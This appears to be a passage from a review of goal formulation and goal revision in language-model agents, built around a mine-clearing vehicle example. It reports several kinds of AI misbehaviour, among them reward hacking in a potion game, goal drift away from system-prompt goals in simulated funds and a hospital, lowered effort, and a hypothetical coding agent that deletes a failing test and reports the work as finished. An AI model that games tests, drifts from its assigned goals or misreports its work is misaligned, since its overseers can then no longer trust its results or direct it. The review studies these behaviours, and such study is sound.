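*The Problem with Problems* (Cox, 2020) defines a problem as a state of the world that limits an agent's choice of potential goals or available actions. This is broader than the definition Kondrakunta and colleagues formalized, in which a problem must restrict a goal already on the agenda. The broader definition better suits the mine at location-e, which rules out the potential goal of opening the lane. However, almost any change limits some potential goal. The mine at location-b, for example, rules out anchoring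 there. The agent therefore still has to know which potential goals matter, and a language model is a plausible source of that knowledge.

### Writing a goal the planner can use

Kondrakunta and colleagues' agent can only formulate goals that eliminate something. An early version of their explanation pattern included an enemy ship, a mine and a friendly ship that might hit the mine. The designers ruled out eliminating the friendly ship because it was not possible. That reason might not hold for a vehicle carrying explosives, so an agent needs to check separately whether it can achieve a goal and whether it is allowed to pursue it.

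A language model can propose other kinds of goal. Suppose Remus has detected a cable beneath the object at location-e. Given that evidence, the object has a 78 per cent chance of being a drifting mine, an 18 per cent chance of being a float and a 4 per cent chance of being a submarine. A model might propose these illustrative goals.

| Goal in English | Goal in the planner's notation |
|---|---|
| There is no mine at location-e. | (not (mine-at location-e)) |
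| Remus has searched the lane near GA2 for other loose mines. | (searched lane-section3) |
| The operators know that a submarine may be laying mines. | (reported submarine1) |
| Remus has caught the submarine. | (apprehended submarine1) |

Translating a goal into a formal version can weaken it. The second goal is meant to ensure that the lane has no loose mines, but Remus cannot observe that directly, so the formal version only requires a search. Remus would satisfy this version even if its sonar missed a mine.

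A goal may also need a term that the planner lacks. *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (Babu, Schillinger and Asfour, 2025) addresses this with TAPAS, in which three language-model agents write a planning problem together. The domain agent defines the types of object, their properties and the actions. The initial-state agent describes the starting situation, and the goal agent writes the goal. If the goal agent needs a missing property, it requests it through a software tool.

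For example, a user wants the blue block on top of the red one, but the planning model has no colours. The goal agent requests a colour property, the domain agent adds it, and the initial-state agent asks the user for the colour of each block. Some goals also require changes to the actions. When a user wanted a tower with the largest block at the bottom and allowed blocks to go only on larger ones, TAPAS added a numeric size and this precondition for stacking block b1 on block b2:

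size(b1) < size(b2)

Babu and colleagues tested such additions on four sets of five problems, using GPT-4o.

| Domain | New requirement | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | colour | 100% |
| Stacking blocks | size, with a changed action | 90% |
| Grippers, carrying objects | battery level, with changed actions | 100% |
| Floortile, painting floor tiles | battery level, with changed actions | 70% |

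Most failures in Floortile occurred because an agent assumed the robot's initial battery level instead of asking the user. The same mistake would be serious for Remus. If a new goal depended on whether a mine was still attached to the seabed and the model guessed the answer, the planner would receive that guess as if it were an observation.

On seven standard planning domains, TAPAS with GPT-4o solved an average of 88 per cent of problems. When an agent wrongly reported that a property was missing, the domain agent rejected the request and kept the original model. In Tyreworld, which involves changing a tyre, the extra properties sometimes produced goals stricter than the user's. A planner given such a goal may do unnecessary work or find no plan. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, TAPAS solved at least 95 per cent of problems in every domain, so better language models may remove many of these errors.

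TAPAS translates goals that users state, so these tests do not show whether a model can choose a sensible goal after a surprise. Its ability to retrieve earlier instructions comes closer. In a simulated house, a user told the system to remember to add the goal of closing the fridge to any task that involved the fridge. Babu and colleagues then cleared the recent context and gave it a similar task that did not mention closing the fridge. TAPAS retrieved the instruction and added the goal. They demonstrated this only once and warn that the system can retrieve memories that resemble the new task but do not apply to it.

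### Testing whether a goal is achievable and permitted

Before adopting a goal g, an agent can require a plan π that satisfies three conditions:

- carrying out π from the current state s_c leads to a state in which g is true
- every state along the way obeys a set of rules K
- cost(π) ≤ B − R

Here, B is the energy or time the agent has left, and R is the reserve it needs for goals it must not sacrifice. A symbolic planner can check all three conditions if it has the rules and costs in formal notation.

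An agent that can rewrite its own action model weakens the first condition. TAPAS allows agents to request changes to actions, and Babu and colleagues acknowledge that the generated actions may not match the robot's real skills. They use another language-model agent to map each plan step to an available skill. If Remus worked this way, a model with the goal of catching the submarine could add an action called "apprehend", and the planner would find a one-step plan. A safer design would let the model add descriptive properties, such as whether a mine is moored, but require people to approve any new action.

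The rules in K can prohibit known dangers, such as entering a restricted area, but designers will not think of every harmful goal. They could instead list the kinds of goal that the agent may adopt. Such a list is more reliable, but it would prevent the agent from responding to a fishing net if nobody had listed nets. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent adopt goals of the listed kinds by itself and refer the rest to an operator.

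### Goals prepared or predicted in advance

An agent in an emergency may not have time to generate and test a goal. Sinha and colleagues' drone chose from a list of fallbacks instead, but even that can take a language model too long, so a later system identified fallback goals during normal operation. Remus usually has time to generate and test its new goals because they concern ships that will arrive later.

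Models can also predict goals before anything goes wrong. *Explainable Reasoning and Learning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, by Dodampegama and Sridharan, describes a household agent that works with a person it has not met before. The two do not communicate, and each receives one task at a time. GPT-4o mini reads the tasks completed so far that day, along with routines from two earlier days, and predicts the next tasks. A validator program with knowledge of the household then removes unsuitable tasks and reorders the rest, for example by putting workstation preparation ahead of packing a lunch box when the person is working from home. The agent plans for the current task and the first predicted task together, so it can collect wine from a cellar on its way to the bedroom for a board game.

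The researchers tested the agent on 100 task routines with a simulated person. The full system also predicted the person's next actions, using simple decision trees with 85 per cent accuracy. When it used these action predictions but did not predict future tasks, the team needed about 1.3 times as many steps and 1.2 times as long. The task predictions had these scores:

| Source of the predictions | Precision (share of predicted tasks that were right) | Recall (share of actual tasks predicted) |
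|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Language model | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Language model with validator | 0.99 | 0.78 |

Predicting goals clearly saved work, but the language model alone was barely more accurate than simple statistics about past routines. Nearly all the improvement came from the validator, which could remove bad predictions but not add missing ones, so recall hardly changed. A fairer comparison would have given the statistical model the same validator. Household routines suit statistics because they repeat. A language model might have a larger advantage after an anomaly, when there are few similar cases to count.

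### How models choose when the choice is free

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested goal choice directly by adapting a computer game in which 175 people had played apprentice alchemists. Each turn, a player chooses one of six potions to brew, then picks ingredients in order and learns whether the potion worked. Some potions need two ingredients and others four. Some recipes share a hidden structure, so learning one can help with another.

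After a short practice with assigned potions, players choose their own goals for 144 turns. They then take a surprise test on all six recipes and on two new potions whose recipes they could work out from the others. Nobody told the human participants about the test or paid them extra for learning recipes, so any effort to learn was largely voluntary.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, each played a text version 50 times. Each prompt included the model's earlier choices, so that it could learn as it played. The researchers measured the variety of goals by their entropy,

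H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of turns spent on potion i. H is 0 if a player always chooses the same potion and about 1.79 if all six are equally common. The table gives averages.

| Measure | People | Gemini | GPT-5 | Claude | Qwen | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct during free play | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct on the six recipes in the test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
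| Correct on the two new potions | 15% | 9% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Repeated the previous goal | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Goal entropy | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

People tended to learn the recipes one after another and then practise them in turn. An entropy of 1.67 is equivalent to dividing the turns equally among about 5.3 potions, and GPT-5's 0.12 is equivalent to about 1.1 potions. The model typically found one easy recipe and kept using it, so it succeeded often during free play but failed most of the test.

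Claude also repeated its goals, but it had much less reason to, because it rarely brewed the potion it had chosen. In all 50 runs, it chose the first potion on the list most often, so the order of the list largely determined whether it attempted an easy potion or a hard one. Qwen favoured potions later in the list. Gemini came closest to the human pattern and learned the six recipes better than people did. Even so, no model's runs resembled any individual person as closely as people resembled one another.

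Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step made it better at achieving its chosen goal but did not make it choose more varied goals. Its success during free play rose to 99 per cent and its rate of repetition to 98 per cent, while its test score reached only 32 per cent. Gemini, by contrast, repeated itself less and learned all six recipes in every run. Telling the models to act as the human participants had little consistent effect. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves raised Claude's success during free play to 45 per cent, but it still chose the same goal almost every time.

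Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5 and Qwen's behaviour as reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known way to get positive feedback. That description may be too harsh, since repeating a success is sensible if the only visible result is whether each potion works. The comparison does show that models and people interpret an open-ended task differently, as people treated it as a chance to learn even though they got no extra reward for doing so.

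The models are old, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort in the main experiment. Molinaro and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-5.4 on the interactive version that people had used, and their conclusions did not change. On a separate goal-choice task, most models again differed from people, while Gemini showed biases similar to people's. The researchers acknowledge that imitating people is not always desirable. For example, a mine-clearing vehicle should usually finish one urgent goal before sampling others.

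The more worrying finding for Remus is that some models chose goals for reasons unrelated to the goals' value, such as their position in a list. An agent can shuffle the candidate goals and query the model again to see whether its choice changes. It should also avoid choosing an easy goal merely because success is likely. It still needs to check whether a goal is permitted. Molinaro and colleagues cite Tessa, a wellness chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended after it suggested weight-loss goals to people with eating disorders. Losing weight is a clear and achievable goal, but it was dangerous for those users.

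### Goals that guide exploration

Agents that explore need a steady supply of goals. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and it can take a long time to complete a task with many steps by chance. ELLM, a 2023 method, uses a language model to suggest goals worth trying, but it has to query the model repeatedly during training.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, instead have a language model write a reusable program that generates goals. Their method, SGRL, takes a text description of the current scene and returns three goals, weighted by importance. The model updates the weights every two million steps as the agent makes progress. It also identifies which actions suit each goal, and SGRL blocks the others. The blocking gets stronger over the first 40 per cent of training,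 then weakens and stops at 80 per cent, so that the agent can learn to ignore bad advice.

The SGRL experiments used Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements across eight levels of difficulty. The hardest is collecting a diamond, which requires a long series of tools. The score combines the success rates for all 22 achievements and rewards a balance between easy and hard ones. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, used no language model.

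| Method | Score after 5 million steps | Deepest level reached | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRL | 33.8% | 8 | 1,850 |
| AdaRefiner, which refines its prompts using feedback | 28.5% | 7 | 30 |
| ELLM | 28.4% | 6 | 90 |
| PPO | 24.8% | 6 | 13,530 |
| Human experts | 50.5% | 8 | – |

Ranking the goals was particularly important. After ten million steps, the full system scored 43.9 per cent. Removing the ranking lowered the score to 35.3 per cent, and the system no longer reached the deepest level. Removing blocking lowered the score to 40.0 per cent. Blocking at a fixed strength gave strong early results but a final score of 38.5 per cent, which suggests that the agent followed the model's advice for too long.

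The comparison counts training steps, but SGRL takes much longer per step than PPO. At the reported rates, PPO could complete about 36 million steps in the roughly 45 minutes SGRL would need for five million. SGRL is therefore most attractive when each step takes a lot of time or money, as it would on a real robot. Because of cost and time limits, the researchers also queried the language models in ELLM and AdaRefiner only once every 200 steps, which may have hurt those methods' performance.

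In SGRL, the language model worked out useful intermediate goals, but people had chosen the overall purpose. The prompt described the game and told the model to include survival needs, resource collection, tool-making and a record of achievements. Similarly, an operator might tell Remus to keep the lane safe and let it decide which hazards to deal with first.

Automated-science systems give models more influence over what is worth pursuing. Molinaro and colleagues observe that such systems, including the AI scientist Kosmos (2025), rest on the idea that models can replace human judgements of what is interesting. The systems have produced impressive results, but this does not show that a model would choose the same questions as a scientist. If a scientific agent shared GPT-5's preference for easy, familiar goals, it might respond to a failed experiment by switching to a question it could already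 answer.

### When the agent misread the request

A surprise may also mean that the agent misunderstood what its operators wanted. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot achieves the stated goal but not the intended one, because it pays immediately from the customer's checking account and triggers overdraft fees.

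Their definition of goal misalignment, which comes from earlier work by Mechergui and Sreedharan, makes this precise. Let G^H be the goals that the person stated and G* all the goals that the person has, including unstated ones. Let T(π, I, D) be the state that results when the agent starts in state I and carries out the actions π under its action model D. The stated goals are misaligned with the person's real goals if there is some π for which

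T(π, I, D) ⊇ G^H but T(π, I, D) ⊉ G*

In other words, the agent could do everything the person asked and still miss something the person wanted. The operators' instructions to Remus fit this definition if their real goal was a safe lane, since Remus could carry them all out and leave the mine at location-e. Removing that mine would then be a new goal for Remus but part of what the operators wanted from the start. However, a single bad sequence of actions is enough to meet the definition, even if the agent would never choose it, so most short instructions would count as misaligned.

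To test whether models could recover hidden goals, Sikes and Sreedharan created 500 problems in five planning domains. They removed one to five goals from the agent's instructions and gave the person some false beliefs about the starting situation. The models received the action rules, both versions of the starting situation, the agent's remaining goals and the plan the person expected. They had to list all the person's real goals and no others.

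None of the models asked questions unless prompted to. In a second experiment, the models did ask questions, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 given the real goals answered them in place of a human user. The table compares results for the main prompt with and without those answers, for the two models with results in every domain.

| Domain | Gemma-4-26B alone | Gemma with answers | Qwen3.5-27B alone | Qwen with answers |
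|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Questions helped both models in Blocksworld, but Qwen did worse in the other four domains. With answers, Qwen's average across the domains fell from 29 to 24 per cent, while Gemma's rose from 18 to 24. The losses probably came mainly from the models adding unwanted goals. The share of responses with at least one such goal rose from 17 to 33 per cent for Gemma and from 11 to 36 per cent for Qwen.

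The simulated user makes the results hard to interpret. It sometimes listed all the real goals, which left little to infer, and sometimes added false information to correct answers. A human operator might be clearer, but would probably not know every goal in formal notation. The models were also fairly small, and frontier models might infer the goals much better. Still, the results are a reason to ask narrow questions. An operator can easily say whether Remus should also clear the mine at location-e, and the agent has less opportunity to turn the answer into several unwanted goals.

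### One goal accepted and one rejected

Remus can now choose among the four goals it proposed for location-e. Suppose it has ten hours of battery left and needs seven and a half to clear GA2 and return home. It can spend up to two and a half hours on something else. If its model of the harbour is right, the net value of a goal g is

V(g) = Σ_c P(c) v(g, c) − k(g)

where P(c) is the probability of cause c, v(g, c) is the benefit of achieving g if that cause is true, and k(g) is the cost. The figures below are invented, with benefits and costs both in hours.

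| Goal | Benefit if the mine drifted | Benefit if a submarine laid it | Benefit if it is a float | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear location-e | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 7.2 |
| Report a possible submarine | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Search for other loose mines | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Catch the submarine | 0 | 100 | 0 | no plan | – |

Remus accepts the goal of clearing location-e. The planner can represent it, a plan exists, the vehicle has permission to clear mines in the lane, and the spare battery charge is enough for the work. The goal also has the highest value because it is useful whether the mine drifted or a submarine laid it. Remus can therefore act without settling on one cause, although it will waste an hour if the object is a float.

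Remus rejects the goal of catching the submarine because none of its actions can achieve it. It has to check feasibility before ranking the goals. Otherwise, catching the submarine could rank above both the report and the search, because a 4 per cent chance of a benefit worth 100 hours has an expected value of four hours before subtracting the time spent pursuing it. Remus can still respond to the possible submarine by surfacing for half an hour to tell its operators.

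## Whether language-model agents already revise their goals

An ordinary language-model agent might revise its goals without a component built for that purpose. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a date parser so that all 40 of a project's tests pass, but the time-zone test needs a missing data file. The agent reads the error and writes that the file is missing, that somebody probably forgot to upload it, and that it will get the other 39 tests passing. That remark contains a discrepancy, an explanation and a new goal. The agent formed this goal without being asked to choose one, unlike the models in Molinaro and colleagues' potion game.

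The user's request is still at the top of the model's input, but the model also reads the history of its thoughts, actions and results before it chooses each action. That history now includes the remark about 39 tests. If the agent then stops at 39, it has revised its goal implicitly, meaning that the change shows only in its behaviour or free text and no separate goal entry has changed.

Such a remark in an agent's log is weak evidence that the agent has revised its goal, because a model's written reasons can contradict its answers, as Gusmão and colleagues found with GPT-4o. It is more useful to test whether something in the agent's history changes what it treats as success from then on.

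### Telling a changed goal from other changes

Let S_0 be the set of outcomes that counted as success when the agent started, and S_t the set that counts at turn t. If the agent revises only its plan, S_t stays equal to S_0. Dropping or weakening a goal enlarges the set, because outcomes that used to count as failures now count as successes. Adding a goal shrinks it, and replacing one goal with another removes some outcomes and adds others.

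Nobody can observe S_t directly, but an experimenter can save a software agent's history, change one thing in it and run the agent again from that point. The tests below use this method on the date parser.

| Change | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Plan revision | The agent stops patching the old parser and installs a library instead. | Let it continue. It still stops only when 40 tests pass. |
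| New subgoal | The agent searches old versions of the project for the missing file. | Give it the file. It ends the search and returns to the tests. |
| Mistake | The agent mistypes a command, runs 39 tests and reports that all of them passed. | Tell it that one test did not run. It resumes work. |
| Obedience to a new instruction | The user writes that the time-zone test can wait, and the agent skips it. | Delete the user's message. The agent tries for 40 again. |
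| Goal revision | The agent deletes the time-zone test and stops. | It knows about the test and has no instruction to skip it, but still treats the work as finished. |

To test for a mistake, the experimenter should tell the agent a fact without asking it to do anything, since otherwise the agent may just be obeying the correction. Supplying the file is also informative when an agent has settled for 39 tests. If the agent then resumes work on the 40th, it had suspended the original goal rather than dropped it.

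A revised goal may be an improvement. Suppose the time-zone test can pass only if the agent copies customers' private addresses into the project. Stopping at 39 and telling the user why would be a warranted revision, because new information bears on whether the goal is worth pursuing and the agent stays within its authority. Goal drift can happen even when nothing relevant to the assigned goal has changed. If an experiment scores only the distance from the original goal, both count as failures.

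### Agents without commitments

*Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025) supports the case that agents already reason about their goals. The paper identifies processes that recur in older architectures such as Soar and checks whether systems built mainly from language models contain them, and many do. ReAct, an early and influential method in which a model writes a thought before each action, follows much of the older observe-decide-act cycle. Other systems break goals into subgoals, or store past episodes and skills. The list deliberately includes partial matches, but it shows that agents have several of the parts that goal reasoning needs.

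Language-model agents largely lack commitment. In many older architectures, including the belief-desire-intention family, an agent generates candidates, commits to one and may later reconsider it. The agent can then keep its choice, make it a candidate again or drop it. ReAct has no explicit commitment step, and Wray and colleagues list reconsideration among the patterns that mainstream language-model agents have not yet adopted. They add that chat models tend to resist major changes of direction, and that language models alone are unreliable at withdrawing earlier conclusions.

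An agent without commitments in effect works out its aim again from its history at every turn. The date-parser agent's input, for example, doesn't mark 40 tests as a commitment or 39 as a departure from it. The agent can therefore change direction without deciding to, or carry on without considering an alternative. Some agents have a reflection step in which the model evaluates its last response. Wray and colleagues consider this similar in function to reconsideration, but point out that the evaluation may be as unreliable as the response.

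Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) raise a stronger, philosophical objection in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They argue that a genuine agent must be able to develop new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may then try cracking whatever else it finds. In their model, an agent's actions and goals depend on what it has learned as an individual, the ways it can act and its surroundings, and they change all three in turn.

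By this standard, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the language-model systems of the time were not yet agents. Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4 that planned and ran chemistry experiments, had a fixed set of four tools and kept no memory from one experiment to the next. "Generative agents", simulated townspeople controlled by a language model, came closer. Each began with a paragraph of biography and stored its experiences. When one organised a Valentine's party, the characters who accepted an invitation changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that these characters meet their standard inside the simulation, but doubt that the design would work as well in the open world.

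Their objection applies to particular designs more than to language models in general. They propose combining the townspeople's memory with Coscientist's tools, and several of the systems that Wray and colleagues list already have long-term memories. The standard is also stricter than the one for goal formulation, which requires only that the agent create a goal nobody gave it. Remus created such a goal at location-e by following a hand-written pattern. The Valentine's party is a weak example of a new goal, since an invitation resembles an instruction and deleting it would presumably restore the old plan. However, some characters declined, so the invitation alone did not determine whether a character would attend.

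### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well agents keep to a goal when under pressure from their surroundings to pursue another. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, with a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its input) that told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Each simulated quarter, the agent read the latest prices and bought or sold shares. The stocks fell into two groups, one for each goal, so money spent on one goal could not serve the other.

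In the pressure experiment, the agent also read news about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders. None of these messages directly told it to change its goal. The drift score compares a run under pressure with a baseline run without it:

GD_actions = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

Here, φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in the baseline run, and φ_e is the same share under pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

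Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per experiment. When the system prompt stated only the goal, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. The drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one.

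Some of the drift under the simpler prompt might be a reasonable reading of a loose instruction. A fund manager who hears that the fund's strategy is hurting pensioners has some reason to ask whether the strategy should change. The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. The experiment scores any move away from the assigned goal, so it can't distinguish a warranted response to stakeholders from drift.

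The correct behaviour was clearer in the goal-switching experiment because Arike and colleagues told the agent, in its system prompt, to pursue profit temporarily, for example until the fund reached $5 billion in assets, and then return to reducing emissions. They varied the length of the temporary phase and scored the ten quarters after it. They also measured drift through inaction, the excess share of the portfolio still in stocks that the agent should have sold.

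Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never scored above zero for goal drift in 240 runs, and it drifted only slightly through inaction after a temporary phase of 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Across the models, agents drifted more by failing to sell the wrong stocks than by buying them. All of these agents were told to change goals, so the experiment measures failure to make a required change.

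The agents that drifted may have had a different goal or only different trading habits. At the end of the runs that combined goal switching with pressure, Arike and colleagues asked each agent to state its goal, and another model classified the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with its assignment, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. The answers closely tracked the drift scores. This is the study's best evidence of goal revision, but each agent could see its trading history when it answered, so it could have inferred a goal from the trades, as an outsider would. Asking the agents before their trades diverged would give stronger evidence.

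### Distance, imitation and reasoning

Arike and colleagues tested three possible causes of drift. One was distance from the system prompt, which might lose influence as more text separates it from the current turn. To test this, they replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. In nearly every case, the agents drifted much less than after a real temporary phase, so distance alone explains little of the drift.

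Another possible cause is imitation. After dozens of quarters of buying for profit, a model may continue because its input contains that pattern. To test this, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages from the temporary phase but replaced all the agent's replies and tool calls with a sentence of random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of these replies, and the models most prone to drift in the original experiment tended to be the most affected. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence "only suggestive".

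The imitation test also shows a weakness in the drift score. An agent that copied the random strings would call no tools and invest nothing, so it would get the maximum score without having adopted profit, or anything else, as its new goal.

The third possibility is that some models are better at reminding themselves of the original goal as they work. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from a history produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued from its own. Claude's purchases showed drift for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's history. Most of the individual differences were not significant, and Claude remained much more reliable than GPT-4o mini with either history.

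Imitation and goal revision predict the same trades as long as the situation stays the same. An experimenter could tell them apart by changing the market so that the old trading pattern lost money. An agent that had adopted profit as its goal should look for a new way to make money, while one continuing a pattern should keep making losing trades.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiments with newer models. Their score describes the current portfolio, so an agent that drifts can later recover:

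GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_system − B_misaligned) / B_total

B_system is the amount invested in line with the assigned goal, B_misaligned is the amount invested against it, and B_total is the total budget. A score of 0 means everything is in stocks that fit the goal, and a score of 1 means everything is in stocks that go against it.

Under the original kind of pressure, the newer models showed zero or near-zero drift over 30 quarters, while GPT-4o mini drifted. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them manage the fund for ten more quarters. In other experiments, they rewrote the system prompt partway through a model's run to assign the opposite goal, or added a user message that contradicted the system prompt. The "thinking" versions in the table reason at length before they answer.

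| Model | Takes over a fund that has drifted | System prompt changes to the opposite goal | User contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | returns to the assigned goal | adopts the new goal | follows the system prompt |
| GPT-5-mini | returns to the assigned goal | adopts the new goal | follows the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | adopts the drift | adopts the new goal | follows the user |
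| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | usually identifies the right goal but pursues it poorly | adopts the new goal | follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | does not consistently return | keeps the old goal | follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | usually identifies the right goal but pursues it poorly | adopts the new goal | follows the system prompt more often than the standard version |
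| Qwen3-235B | adopts the drift | keeps the old goal | follows the system prompt more often than the Gemini and Claude models |

The takeover column comes closest to measuring drift, because the system prompt was explicit and the assignment had not changed. Qwen and the standard Gemini model had resisted the same pressure when they started with an empty history, but they departed from their assigned goal after inheriting thirty quarters of another model's choices, which fits the imitation account. A person who inherited such a fund might suspect that its owners had changed their priorities, but would have little excuse for acting on that suspicion without asking.

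The system-prompt column shows whether a model changes its goal when it should. Qwen and the standard Claude model kept pursuing profit after their instructions told them to reduce emissions, which is an undesirable form of goal stability. Menon and colleagues could not determine whether these models had missed the new prompt or had noticed it but followed the earlier history instead. The researchers had edited the original prompt without announcing the change, so a model could detect it only from the mismatch between its instructions and its own past behaviour.

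In the hardest takeover, GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters, then kept pursuing it for ten more after it should have switched back. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of zero within the next ten quarters. Most of the other models identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift. Under the tests used for the date parser, it looks more like a mistake or a partly executed plan, because the models knew the goal and acted on it.

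One of their results supports that reading. In a takeover under pressure, GPT-5-mini struggled to follow its goal perfectly when the system prompt left unclear whether the budget included existing holdings, but did so consistently when the prompt specified that they were included. At least some of the measured drift therefore came from ambiguity about what the agent had to do.

Menon and colleagues also built a hospital simulation in which the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The pressure came from patients dying in the queue and from messages urging the agent to treat the most severe cases first. The drift score was the proportion of possible ranking errors the agent made, judged by insurance status. Most models resisted the pressure, and most recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. But moving a dying uninsured patient ahead of insured ones raises the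 drift score, even though many people would consider that change warranted. A low score is therefore evidence of obedience, but only weak evidence about whether the model can recognise a goal that deserves to change.

### Effort and lowered standards

An agent can also weaken its goal by accepting a poorer result than it could achieve. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities in pursuit of a given goal. Their score is

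GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π0]) / (E[R_πc*] − E[R_π0])

where E[R] is expected performance, π is the agent, π0 acts at random, and πc* makes the best use of the agent's own abilities. A score of 1 means full use of those abilities. For example, if random choices produce a tower 15 centimetres high, the agent builds one of 16.5, and its abilities should allow 17.5, the score is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. To estimate each model's abilities, they tested it on each part of a task separately and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every part equally well there. In one task, the agent was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent.

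Every model took fewer readings when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and went ahead without them. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Encouraging the model to "really go for it" helped, but did not make it fully goal-directed.

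The agent would behave this way whether it had revised its goal from "the tallest tower" to "a fairly tall tower" or kept the original goal and put less effort into it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measurement. Their score therefore measures effort towards a fixed goal.

They also tested persistence by making a 15-block tower collapse once it reached a certain height, after which the agent could rebuild it or give up. Giving up amounts to dropping the goal, so this test comes closer to measuring goal revision. The models that rebuilt most generally had high goal-directedness scores, but the Gemini models did not fit this pattern. Whether giving up is a fault depends on why the tower fell, since dropping the goal is sensible if the tower is bound to collapse again.

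### Evidence from inside the model

When an agent moves away from the goal it was given, it may be pursuing a different goal or be wrong about where the goal is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to tell these apart by examining a model's internal activations. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of 7 to 15 squares a side, with the whole grid visible as text, and compared its moves with the shortest route.

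They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the activations what the model represented in each square. The best probes classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and usually placed the agent and the goal near, but not exactly at, their true positions. The predictions gave the researchers an approximate map of the grid as the model represented it, so they could check whether the model's wrong moves made sense on that map.

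Between 42 and 74 per cent of the wrong moves, depending on grid size, would have been correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate beliefs explain a substantial share of the failures. Some matches would occur by chance, since the agent has only four possible moves. Arghal and colleagues also report in their conference slides that the maps explain more of the behaviour if they allow for several likely positions of the agent and the goal. This result is weaker than it sounds because extra positions make almost any move easier to justify.

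A better test of competing goals used a key that the agent didn't need. The agent always succeeded in grids where it needed the key to open a door, so the researchers removed the door and left the key. In these grids, 97 per cent of the agent's moves were correct, but it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal, it took the one with the key in 67 per cent of runs.

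Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with goals because collecting keys is common in games. The agent may have acquired a second goal, or it may have mistaken the key for a step towards its assigned goal. Telling the agent explicitly that the grid has no door would help to distinguish these explanations, as would checking whether the probes place the goal at the key's position when the agent turns towards it. The assigned goal never changed during a run, so the study measures how the agent pursues a fixed goal and how a distraction affects it. The probes also show only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

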